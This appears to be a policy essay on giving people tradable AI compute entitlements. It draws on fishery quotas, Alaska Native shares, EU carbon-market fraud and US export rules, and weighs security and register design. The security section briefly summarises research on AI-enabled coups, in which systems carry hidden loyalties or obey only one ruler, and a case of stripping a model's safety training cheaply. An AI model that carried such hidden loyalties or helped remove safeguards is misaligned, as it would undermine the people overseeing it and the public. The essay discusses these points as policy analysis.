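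Tobin (1970), in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, used the term "specific egalitarianism" for the view that people should share certain goods more equally than income. Whether rationing makes sense depends largely on supply. When the total is fixed, as with food in wartime, whatever the rich buy leaves less for everyone else, so equal rations that nobody may sell protect the poor. When producers can make more, a high price leads them to do so, and a government can usually help the poor more by giving them money. Compute falls between these cases. Chips are scarce now, but the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so the case for rations weakens over any period long enough to build more data centres.

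Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution through Markets*, asked when a government that cares about the poor should interfere with prices. The government in their model can't see who is poor, so it looks at who is willing to sell at a low price. Someone who sells for very little often needs the money badly, so an extra dollar probably does them more good than it does the buyer.

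If sellers as a group are poorer than buyers, the best policy in the model is to tax the trade and share the revenue. In the earlier example with a thousand people and e = 1, free trade leaves an ordinary person 30 cents better off. Suppose the government taxes each unit sold at 50 cents and divides the revenue equally. Sellers receive \$1.77 a unit instead of \$1.99, but everybody also gets 22 cents from the tax, and an ordinary person's gain rises to 41 cents. Each heavy user's gain falls from \$294 to \$281. The tax reduces the total benefit of trade by about \$15, or half a percent, and gives the 990 ordinary people \$111 more in total.

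A minimum price can help if some sellers are much poorer than others, even though it leaves some willing sellers without a buyer. Suppose that buyers want 100 standing shares and would pay up to \$50 each, and that 110 holders need cash badly enough to accept \$10. Competition among these holders pushes the price down to \$10, so they gain nothing by selling. If the government sets a minimum of \$40 and chooses sellers by lottery, 100 of the 110 sell and gain \$30 each. The same minimum would work badly if it drew thousands of better-off holders into the lottery, because they would win most of the places.

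Neither policy closes the market. A government that can tax incomes effectively also has less need for them, because it can help the poor directly.

### Capital instead of cash

A government could also hand out money instead of entitlements. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals for sharing the gains from artificial general intelligence (by which they mean AI and robots that can replace most human work) by how much control over capital each would give ordinary people. Charity from the owners of robots gives the least, followed by basic income, a state wealth fund and individually owned shares in companies. People would have the most control if each citizen owned physical equipment with a "kill switch" that could shut it down.

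They give three reasons to hand out capital instead of cash. People may save too little or invest badly. Widely held capital may protect everybody from the political influence of the very rich, a benefit that individual buyers would ignore. And the state can do some things more cheaply in bulk, such as managing a fund and voting its shares.

Trammell and Ho also give the reply that people who want the security of capital could buy it with their basic income, while people who trust the next payment could spend all of their income. This is a good answer to the worry about saving, at least for anyone who thinks adults should be free to make their own mistakes. It doesn't answer the worry about political influence, for the same reason that the polluter's neighbours fail to pay the landowner.

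An entitlement that people can sell at any time for a fair price is nearly the same as cash, except that some people will keep it out of habit. So anyone who prefers entitlements to a basic income because they spread control of compute needs some limit on selling. Without one, they might as well support a basic income.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) write in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate holdings of universal basic capital, or its effect on income inequality would collapse. They do not model the sales, and the claim is too strong. Someone who sells at a fair price and buys other capital with the money is as rich as before, so inequality rises only if sellers spend the money or accept too little. But in the paper's long-run scenario, AI can do all essential work and nearly all income goes to the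 owners of physical capital, so a person who had sold early and spent the money would have no wages to fall back on.

They also find that a capital tax paid out as basic income would equalise after-tax incomes in much the same way without changing who owns anything. But they expect that owners would have more reason to dodge the tax and lobby for smaller payments.

### What each limit affects

Governments have tried seven main kinds of limit. They differ a great deal in whether they affect ownership, control or use.

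| Limit | Ownership | Control | Use | Usual way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sale at all | Stays equal | Can pass to managers | Stays equal | Informal sale or lending |
| Lease but no sale | Stays equal | Passes to whoever has the leases | Can concentrate | Very long leases |
| Use by the owner only | Limited to people who use the resource | Mostly stays with owners | Limited to what owners can use | Hired operators |
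| Holding cap | Limited at the top | Limited if the cap counts affiliates | Limited if the cap counts leases | Leases and extra accounts |
| Approved buyers | Limits who, not how much | Limits who, not how much | Little effect | Qualifying on paper |
| Delayed sale | Stays equal until the date | Little effect | Little effect | Contracts signed in advance |
| Pooled trust | Fixed, in common | Concentrated in the trustees | Little effect | Trustees who favour themselves |

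### Owners on board in Alaska

Alaska's regulators combined several of these limits when they introduced halibut and sablefish quotas in 1995. Most quota may belong only to individuals, who must be on board when the fish are caught. The main exception is quota for ships that also process fish at sea, which companies may own and lease out. Most quota can also be used only on boats up to a length set by its class.

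People who started with little quota received it as a block, which they can sell only whole. No one may own more than a set number of blocks, and anyone with more than one may not own unblocked quota. These rules make it hard to build a large business from small holdings.

The rules did not stop the number of owners from falling. The number of halibut quota holders fell from 4,831 at initial issuance to 2,223 at the end of 2024, according to *Changes in Halibut QS Holdings between Initial Issuance and Currently Issued* by NOAA Fisheries (also called the National Marine Fisheries Service). The number of sablefish holders fell from 1,055 to 810. The halibut decline was about 2.6% a year, almost as fast as the decline in red snapper quota holders in the Gulf of Mexico (2.8%), where the rules are much looser.

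The rules may have had more effect on who the remaining owners are. In the largest halibut area, the number of holders fell from 3,073 to 1,118, but people with Alaskan addresses held 64% of the quota both at the start and in 2024. Spiegel and colleagues studied four American schemes and judged that this one does the most to keep fishing communities involved.

Owners have still found ways to keep their fishing rights without doing the fishing themselves. Those who employed skippers before the scheme began could continue to do so, and a hired skipper works much as a leaseholder would. Other owners meet the rule by travelling on the boat while the crew does the work.

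Alaska also has pooled ownership. Six organisations representing villages on the Bering Sea and the Aleutian Islands receive a fixed share of the catch, including 20% to 100% of the halibut and sablefish quota in some areas, and must reinvest the profits locally. Villages along the Gulf of Alaska could later set up similar bodies, but these had to buy their quota. According to a 2024 review that Spiegel and colleagues cite, many small rural communities still have little access to the fishery because few of their residents own quota. A pool is much easier to build if it is given its share at the start than if it has to buy one later.

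### What the limits cost

Kroetz, Sanchirico and Lew (2015), in *Efficiency Costs of Social Objectives in Tradable Permit Programs*, compared the prices of restricted and unrestricted Alaskan quota and estimated that the boat classes and blocks reduced the value of halibut quota by 25% and of sablefish quota by 9%. Resources' *The Costs of Competing Goals in Fishery Management* puts the cost from 2000 to 2011 at \$73 million for the boat classes and \$28 million for the blocks in the halibut fishery, and at \$36 million and \$8 million in the sablefish fishery.

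Quota owners bear these losses. A newcomer with a small boat benefits from the lower price, which partly offsets the barrier that high quota prices pose to new fishers elsewhere.

Iceland limits trade in yearly catch rights as well as ownership. A company may not sell more than half of the rights it receives each year, and small boats trade in a separate market. Aspelund (2025), in *Redistribution in Environmental Permit Markets*, found that when small boats gained the right to trade in 2001, the more productive boats increased their share of the catch by 15 percentage points and demand for crew fell by 12%. Using a model of the fishery, Aspelund estimated that the limit on sales cut the gains from trade by 15% and the separate market for small boats cut them by 5%.

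The limits protected jobs better than they redistributed money. The separate market cost about \$76,000 in lost profit per job created, which is within the normal range for government job schemes. The rule on using half cost \$6.19 for each dollar it moved from the better-paid half of fishery workers to the other half, nearly four times what it costs through the American tax system.

The rule also constrained companies. In 16% of cases a company used just over half of its yearly rights, as one would expect if it wanted to sell more. Those companies caught about 10% less per day than similar companies not at the limit, so the rule kept less productive boats at sea.

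### A cap that counts the wrong thing

The Gulf of Mexico's red snapper scheme began in 2007 with a cap on the quota one owner may hold. Regulators set the cap at 6.0203%, the largest share anyone received at the start. This guarantees at least 17 owners and keeps the HHI of ownership below about 600, as long as regulators know who the owners are.

The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Gulf of America Red Snapper Individual Fishing Quota Report* (2025) states that there is no cap on yearly catch rights or on their use. The cap on shares limited one owner to about 451,000 of the 7.49 million pounds available in 2024. An owner who wanted to land 10% of the total could lease the other 298,000 pounds at the average price of \$4.32 a pound, for about \$1.3 million. An official review quoted by Spiegel and colleagues found that companies do this routinely. In every species group, the largest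 producers almost always landed more than the cap on shares would have allowed.

Owners can also spread quota over several accounts. NOAA (2023), the fisheries service's parent agency, lists getting around the cap as one reason people open related accounts, along with harmless reasons such as keeping a boat and its quota in separate companies. The review concluded that one or more businesses could own or control more than the cap in each category.

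The record of accounts shows an early jump in concentration:

| Date | Accounts with red snapper shares | Accounts with at least 1.5% | Their share of the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2007 | 554 | 14 | 37% |
| End of 2007 | 497 | 17 | 46% |
| End of 2024 | 331 | 17 | 47% |

Nearly all of the growth in large accounts happened in the first year, when only people with a federal permit to fish commercially for reef fish, or to deal in them, could join the scheme. That restriction lasted five years and did not prevent concentration. Since 2012 any American citizen or permanent resident has been able to join, but large accounts have not gained any further share of the quota.

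The end of the rule may have changed who owns the quota. Accounts without a fishing permit held about 30% of it by 2015 and have kept roughly that share since, although some belong to people who fish through another account. More fishers now lease. Of the accounts with yearly catch rights, 7% had no shares in 2007, compared with 44% in 2024. A fisher who leases at \$4.32 a pound and sells the fish at the average price of \$6.40 has \$2.08 a pound left to pay for the boat, fuel and crew.

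Regulators now want to restore the old rule. The Gulf of Mexico Fishery Management Council's draft *Permit Requirements in Individual Fishing Quota Programs* (2026) would require a commercial fishing permit to open or keep an account. Owners without one would have a year to comply or sell, after which the government would take back their shares. Many of them bought legally under rules that had been in force for years, so restoring the rule would be much harder than keeping it would have been. A permit also doesn't prove that its holder fishes. Under a companion proposal, owners would have to show that they land fish or lose their shares, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Gulf of America Individual Fishing Quota Program Reminders*.

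### Shares that nobody may sell

Alaska Native corporations have kept their shares from being sold for longer than American fishing quotas have existed. In 1971 the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (ANCSA) transferred land and money to new regional and village corporations in return for an end to Native land claims. According to a Government of Canada publication, each Alaska Native alive at the time could receive 100 shares in a regional corporation, and village residents could receive another 100 in a village corporation. The law barred sales of these shares for twenty years.

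Native leaders worried that outsiders would buy the corporations, and with them the land, as soon as the ban expired in 1991. Before then, the U.S. Congress amended the law so that each corporation's ban continues unless its shareholders vote to lift it. Holders may not pledge their shares or sell them in advance, and creditors can't seize them, as *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations* explains.

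A document in a White House counsel's file at the Reagan Library objected to the change. It argued that the 1971 law had assured holders of a fair price if they chose to sell after twenty years, and that the new law in essence extended the ban indefinitely because the procedures for a vote were so complex and burdensome. That was a reasonable prediction, since the corporations have kept their shares off the market.

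The ban has held partly because it is easy to enforce. The corporation keeps the register and pays the dividends, so someone who buys shares informally has to trust the seller to pass the money on every year.

It has not solved every problem. People born after 1971 could at first only inherit shares or receive them as gifts. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reports that shareholders of five of the 13 regional corporations have voted to issue new shares to them, even though this can reduce the dividend on existing shares. A ban on sales also prevents people from spreading their risk. GAO reports that one regional corporation had been insolvent since 2007, and its shareholders had no chance to sell before it failed.

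American food benefits are harder to police because shops accept them as payment. Recipients may spend them only on food, but some shops exchange them for a smaller amount of cash. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that shops bought about 1.5% of all benefits this way in 2012–14, or \$1.1 billion a year. In 1993, when most recipients still used paper coupons, the rate was 3.8%. These estimates leave out deals between individuals, such as buying groceries for a neighbour in exchange for cash.

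The rate is low partly because few recipients gain anything by selling. Most households would spend at least as much on food without the benefit, so it frees up their own money and they have no reason to sell it at a discount. But a person with no use for compute gets nothing from the year's 21 chip-hours unless they sell them, so people would probably evade a ban on selling compute much more often.

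### Which limits suit compute

A scheme could let people sell each year's allotment but not their right to future allotments. Long leases would get around this restriction, as they did with the schools' airwaves, so the law would also have to limit the length of contracts with buyers and managers, perhaps to one year.

The cost would fall on people who need a lump sum. The holder with credit-card debt in the earlier example would lose as much as \$1,000 by having to keep the share.

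An Icelandic-style rule that people must keep half of their allotment would change nothing in the example with a thousand people and e = 1, because ordinary people keep half anyway. With e = 1.5, they would like to sell 91% of their compute, and the rule would reduce the top 1%'s share of use from 91% to about 50%. The price would rise from \$4.94 to \$7.32. An ordinary person would receive \$3.66 instead of \$4.49 but would keep half a unit, and by their own valuation would be about 20 cents better off. A limit on sales can thus help sellers as a group, since buyers have to compete for less compute.

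But at \$7.32 each of them would want to sell 95% of their compute, so everyone would have a reason to break the rule that helps them all. The issuer also couldn't prove much by checking that people had used their half. A boat required to go to sea comes back with fish, but a person required to use up ten chip-hours could have a model generate text they don't need.

Caps must be set carefully when there are billions of holders. A cap of 1% of all entitlements would let one company own the shares of 82 million people and 100 companies own everything. A cap of ten shares per owner would guarantee at least 820 million owners, but no company could run a business on ten shares. The obvious compromise is a very low cap on standing shares and a higher one on the compute a company buys each year. Under Altman's 2025 split, a 1% cap on yearly purchases would hold the five largest owners of AI compute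 to about 45% of the world total, compared with 83% if they bought every entitlement.

A cap on holdings has to count everything that the same people control. Iceland's cap ignores stakes below half, the Gulf's misses some related accounts, and Dish owned 85% of two firms that claimed to be very small businesses. A better test would add up holdings linked by a stake of 10% or 20%, by a loan for the purchase, or by a contract that delivers the compute to the same customer. California's carbon market shows that a regulator can treat allowances for a company's own needs more generously than allowances for resale, but a compute regulator would have to know what those needs are.

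A delay before people could sell their shares would give them time to learn what compute is worth to them, but it would work poorly as permanent protection. As the Alaska Native deadline approached, Congress had to choose between the people who wanted to sell and those who feared a buyout, and a compute scheme would eventually face the same choice.

Governments could also let companies hold all the rights and give people only the money. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Larsen and colleagues for governments to auction permits to build compute and robots, let companies trade them, and pay the revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". People would have no shares to sell too cheaply, but they would depend on the government to keep paying. Basic income has the same weakness, which leads others to prefer giving people capital.

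Every limit on use requires someone to check who is using an account, which is harder for compute than for fish. A fingerprint check at login ensures that the holder is present, much as Alaska's rule requires the owner to be on the boat, but it doesn't show whose work the machine is doing. Suppose a design firm pays a student \$40 to run its jobs on the student's allotment. The student types the instructions, an AI agent does the work, and the firm receives the files. The issuer's records would look the same if the student were doing ordinary freelance work for the firm, which no sensible rule would forbid.

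Reading everybody's instructions would be intrusive and would not settle the question. Issuers could instead look for patterns, such as thousands of accounts running nearly identical tasks. This would miss a firm that borrows 50 accounts and probably catch one that borrows 100,000, but catching the larger firm matters more if the aim is to prevent concentration.

If people could redeem their compute hours only as answers from a finished model, a company that borrowed their accounts could not use them for a large training run. But it could still collect the answers and train a smaller model on them.

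## Security: who would hold the compute

Free trade in entitlements creates three security risks. First, a hostile state or a criminal group could buy compute that it couldn't get elsewhere. An army or a ransomware gang could also borrow accounts, a practice that does little harm when a design firm borrows a student's. Second, one buyer, not necessarily a hostile one, could gather enough compute to train a leading model or dominate a country's politics. Third, thieves could steal entitlements or invent people to hold them.

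These risks involve very different amounts of compute, so a rule that prevents one may do nothing about another. They also exist without entitlements, since anyone with money can rent chips and anyone can download an open model. Entitlements would add to the danger only if they were easier to buy unnoticed than ordinary cloud time.

### How many people's allotments make a training run

Sastry, Heim and colleagues note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that laboratories increasingly keep the size of their training runs secret. Older runs are easier to estimate. Sastry and colleagues put GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. They assume that an H100 chip peaks at 990 trillion operations a second and that training achieves about 30% of that, so GPT-4 would have taken about 19 million H100-hours.

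The best public guide to the size of runs in 2026 is the size of the data centres. Suppose a laboratory devotes a data centre like Colossus 1, with 300,000 H100-equivalents, to a single run for three months. The table gives the size of each run in yearly allotments of 21 chip-hours, and its cost at \$2.64 per chip-hour.

| Training run | Chip-hours | People's yearly allotments | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
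| GPT-4 | 19 million | 0.9 million | \$49 million |
| 10²⁶ operations, the American reporting threshold set in 2023 | 94 million | 4.5 million | \$247 million |
| Colossus 1 for three months | 657 million | 31 million | \$1.7 billion |

The last row could be too high or too low. Laboratories also use their data centres to serve customers, which would make the run smaller, but they can train across several sites, which would make it larger. If people received only 40% of the world's compute, as in Altman's 2025 sketch, the run would take 78 million people's allotments.

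Many governments could afford \$1.7 billion, though a gang could not. Thirty-one million people are only 0.4% of humanity, so if each buyer could purchase up to 1% of all entitlements a year, one buyer could get 2.6 times what it would need to fill Colossus 1 for three months. A cap strict enough to keep a market competitive can therefore be far too loose for security.

Growth makes this worse. If the world's compute triples each year for three years, the same 657 million chip-hours will take the allotments of only 1.2 million people. The most advanced runs will probably have grown too, so a percentage cap would still limit how far one buyer could get ahead of its rivals. But some models may be dangerous even if others have better ones. Sastry and colleagues point out that better algorithms and chips make a given level of capability cheaper every year. To keep people from reaching a dangerous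 level, regulators would have to set the limit as a number of chip-hours and lower it over time.

All of this assumes that the buyer can redeem the hours on linked chips, which large training runs need.

### What a criminal needs

Criminals need very little compute. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who spent \$200 using one graphics chip to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, which then complied with most harmful requests. Today \$200 rents an H100 for about 76 hours, less than four people's yearly allotments.

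A black market in model access already exists. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

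One could argue from this report that legal resale would make things worse, because millions of sellers would not know who their buyers were. One could also argue that it would help, because people who could sell spare access legally would have less reason to use the black market, and a legal market can check identities. The second argument is stronger for ordinary sellers than for criminals, who would pay extra to avoid the check or pay someone with a clean record to buy for them. Either way, criminals could still run open models on their own chips, so a market in entitlements would probably change the cost of small-scale crime only slightly.

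### Known controllers or few controllers

People who work on these dangers disagree about whether concentration helps or hurts. The case for concentration begins with the fact that anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model, but a chip that one person is using is not available to anyone else. Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes compute the easiest ingredient of AI to govern. Chips are easy to count, their owners can deny people access to them, and large clusters need so much power and equipment that they are hard to hide.

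The supply chain makes it much easier for a government to find out who could train a dangerous model, because it has only a few firms to ask. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A few cloud providers own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models. The government has to ask before training ends, because afterwards thieves or the developer could spread copies that run on modest hardware. Fines and lawsuits are a poor substitute for early checks if the harm is too large for anyone to pay for.

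On this view, a market that spread chips among millions of owners would be a security problem. Sastry and colleagues accept that their approach would work less well if developers learned to train large models on widely dispersed machines.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the people who control the compute could use it to seize power. A coup has always required soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a would-be ruler would need only those systems. A leader could openly deploy systems that obey nobody else, a developer could train hidden loyalties into systems that others rely on, or a small group could keep the strongest capabilities, such as hacking, to itself. Checks on customers would not catch these people, because they would run the companies and governments that do the checking.

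The amount of compute determines how many copies of a model can work at once. At the earlier figures of 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and 0.0005 watt-hours per token, one chip produces about 2.2 million tokens an hour. If a copy doing a person's desk work writes ten tokens a second, one chip could run about 60 copies, and 1% of the world's compute could run 12 million. The true number is probably lower, since agents read far more than they write, but even a tenth of it would be 1.2 million copies, comparable to the staff of a large civil service.

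Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that technology companies would devote most of their compute to people's own goals. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, replies that the companies would still decide how to allocate it. She prefers rules that the public can enforce, and suggests the duties that American law has long placed on telephone networks and utilities, such as serving every customer on equal terms.

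The two positions are more compatible than they look, because monitoring requires knowing who the large users are, which is possible even if there are many of them. Suppose 1,000 organisations each use 0.1% of the world's compute, all in registered data centres. Each would have about 20,000 chips, a fifteenth as many as Colossus 1, and the HHI of compute use would be 10. A regulator could check all of them, since the EU's carbon market already covers more than ten times as many installations. Monitoring relies on a small number of chip factories and large data centres, but the companies that run them don't have to be the ones that use the compute.

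A conflict remains over who does the monitoring. A government that could see and stop any large computing job would have the kind of power that Davidson and colleagues fear. Sastry and colleagues concede this, and warn that officials could use such controls to suppress dissent and that companies could capture the regulator. One of their more speculative ideas is to divide the power by having chips start a very large run only when several parties have approved it, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. But this would also give each party a lot of power, because it could block useful work.

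Entitlements offer less protection here than they seem to, because their holders can't switch anything off, whereas the machine owners Trammell and Ho describe have a kill switch. If the five largest owners of AI compute stopped honouring entitlements in a crisis, an equal distribution of entitlements would not help anyone until a court stepped in.

Goodman's remedy also conflicts with screening, since a company that has to serve everyone can't turn away suspicious customers at its own discretion. A law could reconcile the two by listing the grounds for refusal and letting customers appeal. That would also make it harder for a provider to refuse a rival by calling it a security risk.

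### Nationality tests for fish and airwaves

Other tradable rights come with rules about who may own them. American law lets only citizens, permanent residents and companies organised in the United States acquire the fishing quota described earlier. The rule for fishing boats is stricter. If a company owns one, American citizens must own and control at least 75% of the company at every layer of ownership. Iceland generally limits foreign stakes in its fishing companies to 25%.

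These tests are easier to pass than they sound, because foreign investors can own a company organised in the United States. Blue Harvest, the New England quota owner that went bankrupt, belonged to an investment firm owned by a European billionaire family.

The Communications Act of 1934 bars foreign governments from holding mobile licences. It also limits foreign investors to 20% of a company that holds a licence directly and 25% of its American parent. The FCC may allow more than 25% if it thinks this would not harm the public, and it has often done so. In 2001, for example, it let Deutsche Telekom, then partly owned by the German state, buy the company that became T-Mobile.

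When SoftBank of Japan bought most of Sprint in 2013, the American government attached conditions to the deal. It could approve one member of Sprint's board and veto some purchases of network equipment, and Sprint had to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Clearwire's network. These conditions let officials control what SoftBank could do with the network without blocking the purchase. Officials can impose such conditions on a handful of very large deals, and could impose them on a company that bought the allotments of 10 million people, but not on every \$55 sale.

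A nationality test also works better for fishing quotas and spectrum licences than it would for compute. A boat has to bring its catch ashore and a transmitter has to stand in its licence area, but a data centre in Ohio can serve a user anywhere. An American company could buy entitlements legally and immediately sell the results abroad.

### Tax fraud and theft in the carbon market

The EU's carbon market shows how criminals attack a right that exists only as an entry in a database. The largest fraud exploited value-added tax (VAT) and was unrelated to emissions. In 2008 and 2009, a trader could buy allowances from another EU country without paying VAT but had to charge it on sales at home.

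Suppose a trader buys 100,000 allowances abroad for €14 each, or €1.4 million, and sells them at home for the same price plus 20% VAT, or €1.68 million. The trader owes the tax office the €280,000 in VAT but disappears before paying. Fraudsters had done this for years with mobile phones, which they had to ship across borders. Allowances didn't need shipping, so fraudsters could repeat the scheme with the same ones several times a day.

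Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in December 2009 that fraud had cost governments about €5 billion in 18 months and made up as much as 90% of trading in some countries. High trading volume was therefore a misleading sign of a healthy market. France and Britain stopped charging VAT on allowances in 2009. In 2010 the EU let its members make the buyer responsible for the tax instead of the seller, so dishonest sellers never received the money.

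Thieves then took 1.6 million allowances from the Romanian account of Holcim, a cement company, in November 2010. In January 2011, while a bomb threat emptied the Czech registry's building, thieves took about 475,000 allowances, worth nearly €7 million, from a trading company's account there. The European Commission suspended transfers in all the national registries and estimated the recent thefts at around two million allowances, worth close to €30 million.

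Weak security in one country put the whole EU carbon market at risk, because an allowance stolen in Prague was valid in Paris. The EU replaced the national registries with a single one in 2012 and tightened the identity checks for opening an account. It also required a second person to approve many transfers, and delayed some by about a day to give victims time to notice.

Courts had to decide who should bear the loss when a thief sold stolen allowances. In *Armstrong v Winnington* (2012), a fraudster tricked a German manufacturer into revealing its login details and sold 21,000 of its allowances to a British trading company. The English High Court made the trading company pay because it had bought them despite its suspicions. EU rules later protected buyers who act in good faith. Both approaches give buyers a reason to ask where the allowances came from.

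Compute shares could use most of these protections. A one-day delay matters little to someone selling a lasting share, and a registry could return a stolen one. Yearly allotments are harder to protect, because a thief can use up the chip-hours before the victim notices, and nobody can give them back. The EU's account holders were companies, and many had staff who managed their allowances. A compute scheme would have billions of accounts worth about \$55 a year each, and many of their owners would rarely look at them.

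Because people would receive shares just for being alive, the scheme would also face a kind of fraud that carbon markets did not. If 1% of registered holders were dead, duplicated or invented, whoever controlled those 82 million accounts would have 1.7 billion chip-hours a year, more than twice the largest run in the table. The issuer would therefore have to confirm that each share belongs to a different living person. That would be hard to do for the roughly 850 million people who, by the World Bank's estimate, have no official proof of identity. Many of them are among those who would gain most from selling.

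### The rules on compute in December 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had concluded in January 2009 that those controls did not cover providing computing power remotely, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

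A new rule narrows that gap. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. BIS said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the chip controls. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

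"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 this is 990 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. In a year, 760 H100s could do about a third of the computing that went into GPT-4.

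The threshold equals the yearly allotments of about 317,000 people. Unless the exporter had a licence, a Chinese company could not lawfully collect that many allotments from around the world and redeem them at a data centre filled with newly exported American chips. It could split them among several unlinked data centres and stay under the threshold at each, but then it couldn't easily train one large model.

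A worldwide scheme would clash with the policy behind the rule. Under an equal split, China's 1.4 billion people would be entitled to 17% of the compute, or about 3.4 million H100-equivalents. They could then sell it to Chinese companies, even though the United States would be trying to deny those companies compute.

The rule may still change, as the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for American companies there, because officials think buyers have diverted chips through these countries. It formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system but which the government never enforced.

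General rules on customer identity have made less progress. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify foreign customers who rent enough compute for very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. The bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said adversaries should not get around the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy".

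Voluntary reporting is weak because a provider that reports a customer may lose that customer's revenue. Sastry and colleagues make the same point about letting cloud companies decide who gets access. The November rule concerns exports, but it may do more to establish identity checks, because a data centre that wants to keep buying American chips now has good reason to find out who ultimately owns its large customers.

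China's approach focuses on models rather than chips. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

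An entitlement that provides answers from a Chinese model running in China would therefore fall outside the draft's controls, whoever bought it abroad. If the same company installed a restricted model in a data centre in Brazil to serve Brazilian holders, the controls would apply. So the legal treatment of an entitlement would depend on whether it provided chip-hours or answers, and on where the machines were.

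### What a register would have to record

Public data would not be enough to enforce any of this. Epoch AI's figures credit rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, not to the laboratory that uses them. They leave out compute that Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds, and they don't include the country each chip is in. An official register would need to link each large block of compute to the organisation that uses it and to that organisation's ultimate owner, as the November rule does. It would also need to include leases, management contracts and loans secured on entitlements.

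Much of the other information already exists, because cloud providers bill by the chip-hour and know which chips each customer uses and how they are connected. Sastry and colleagues add that training and everyday use look different from outside, because a cluster that answers questions has constant internet traffic while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored nearby. A regulator could often spot a large training run without reading anything the customer typed.

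Most people could stay out of the detailed part of the register. Suppose reporting started at 1,000 people's allotments, or 21,000 chip-hours a year, worth about \$55,000. Even if every entitlement in the world were sold, at most 8.2 million buyers could reach that level, or one for every thousand people. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale compute out of such controls.

But a buyer could stay below any threshold by splitting its purchases. It could gather the allotments of 317,000 people through 320 companies that each bought just under 1,000. American tax law addresses a similar trick by requiring businesses to report cash payments above \$10,000 even when the customer splits them across related transactions. Finding related purchases of compute would mean comparing payments, directors and delivery addresses across many small accounts, most of which belong to people who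 have done nothing wrong.

| What the register records | Danger it helps to catch | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| That each share belongs to one living person | Invented holders and theft | Everybody's identity |
| Who ultimately owns and controls large holdings | Hostile states, a dominant buyer | Little about individuals |
| Hours used, type of chip, how the chips are linked | Large training runs | Companies' trade secrets |
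| Ties between small accounts | Split purchases | Payments and business contacts of many innocent people |
| What users ask the models to do | Criminal use | Nearly everything |

The second and third kinds of record are worth keeping because they concern a few thousand organisations and address the most serious dangers. Reading everyone's requests isn't justified, since criminals could switch to open models and everybody else would lose their privacy. Linking small accounts is harder to judge, but it would be easier to justify if investigators could do it only after finding a large unexplained block of compute and getting a court's permission.

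Even a limited register would attract spies. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with reports on every large user would know how each country and company was progressing, and that rivals would try to steal the reports. They hope cryptography will let a company prove it has followed a rule without revealing anything else. Similar methods might let people prove they are real without giving their names. These methods are still at an early stage.

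If the companies that own the data centres kept the register, they could see which of their customers were becoming competitors, and a security ministry might use the register against political opponents. An independent body that could see large holdings, but needed a court order to cut anyone off, would satisfy most of what Sastry and colleagues want from monitoring without giving the keeper the power that Davidson and colleagues fear.
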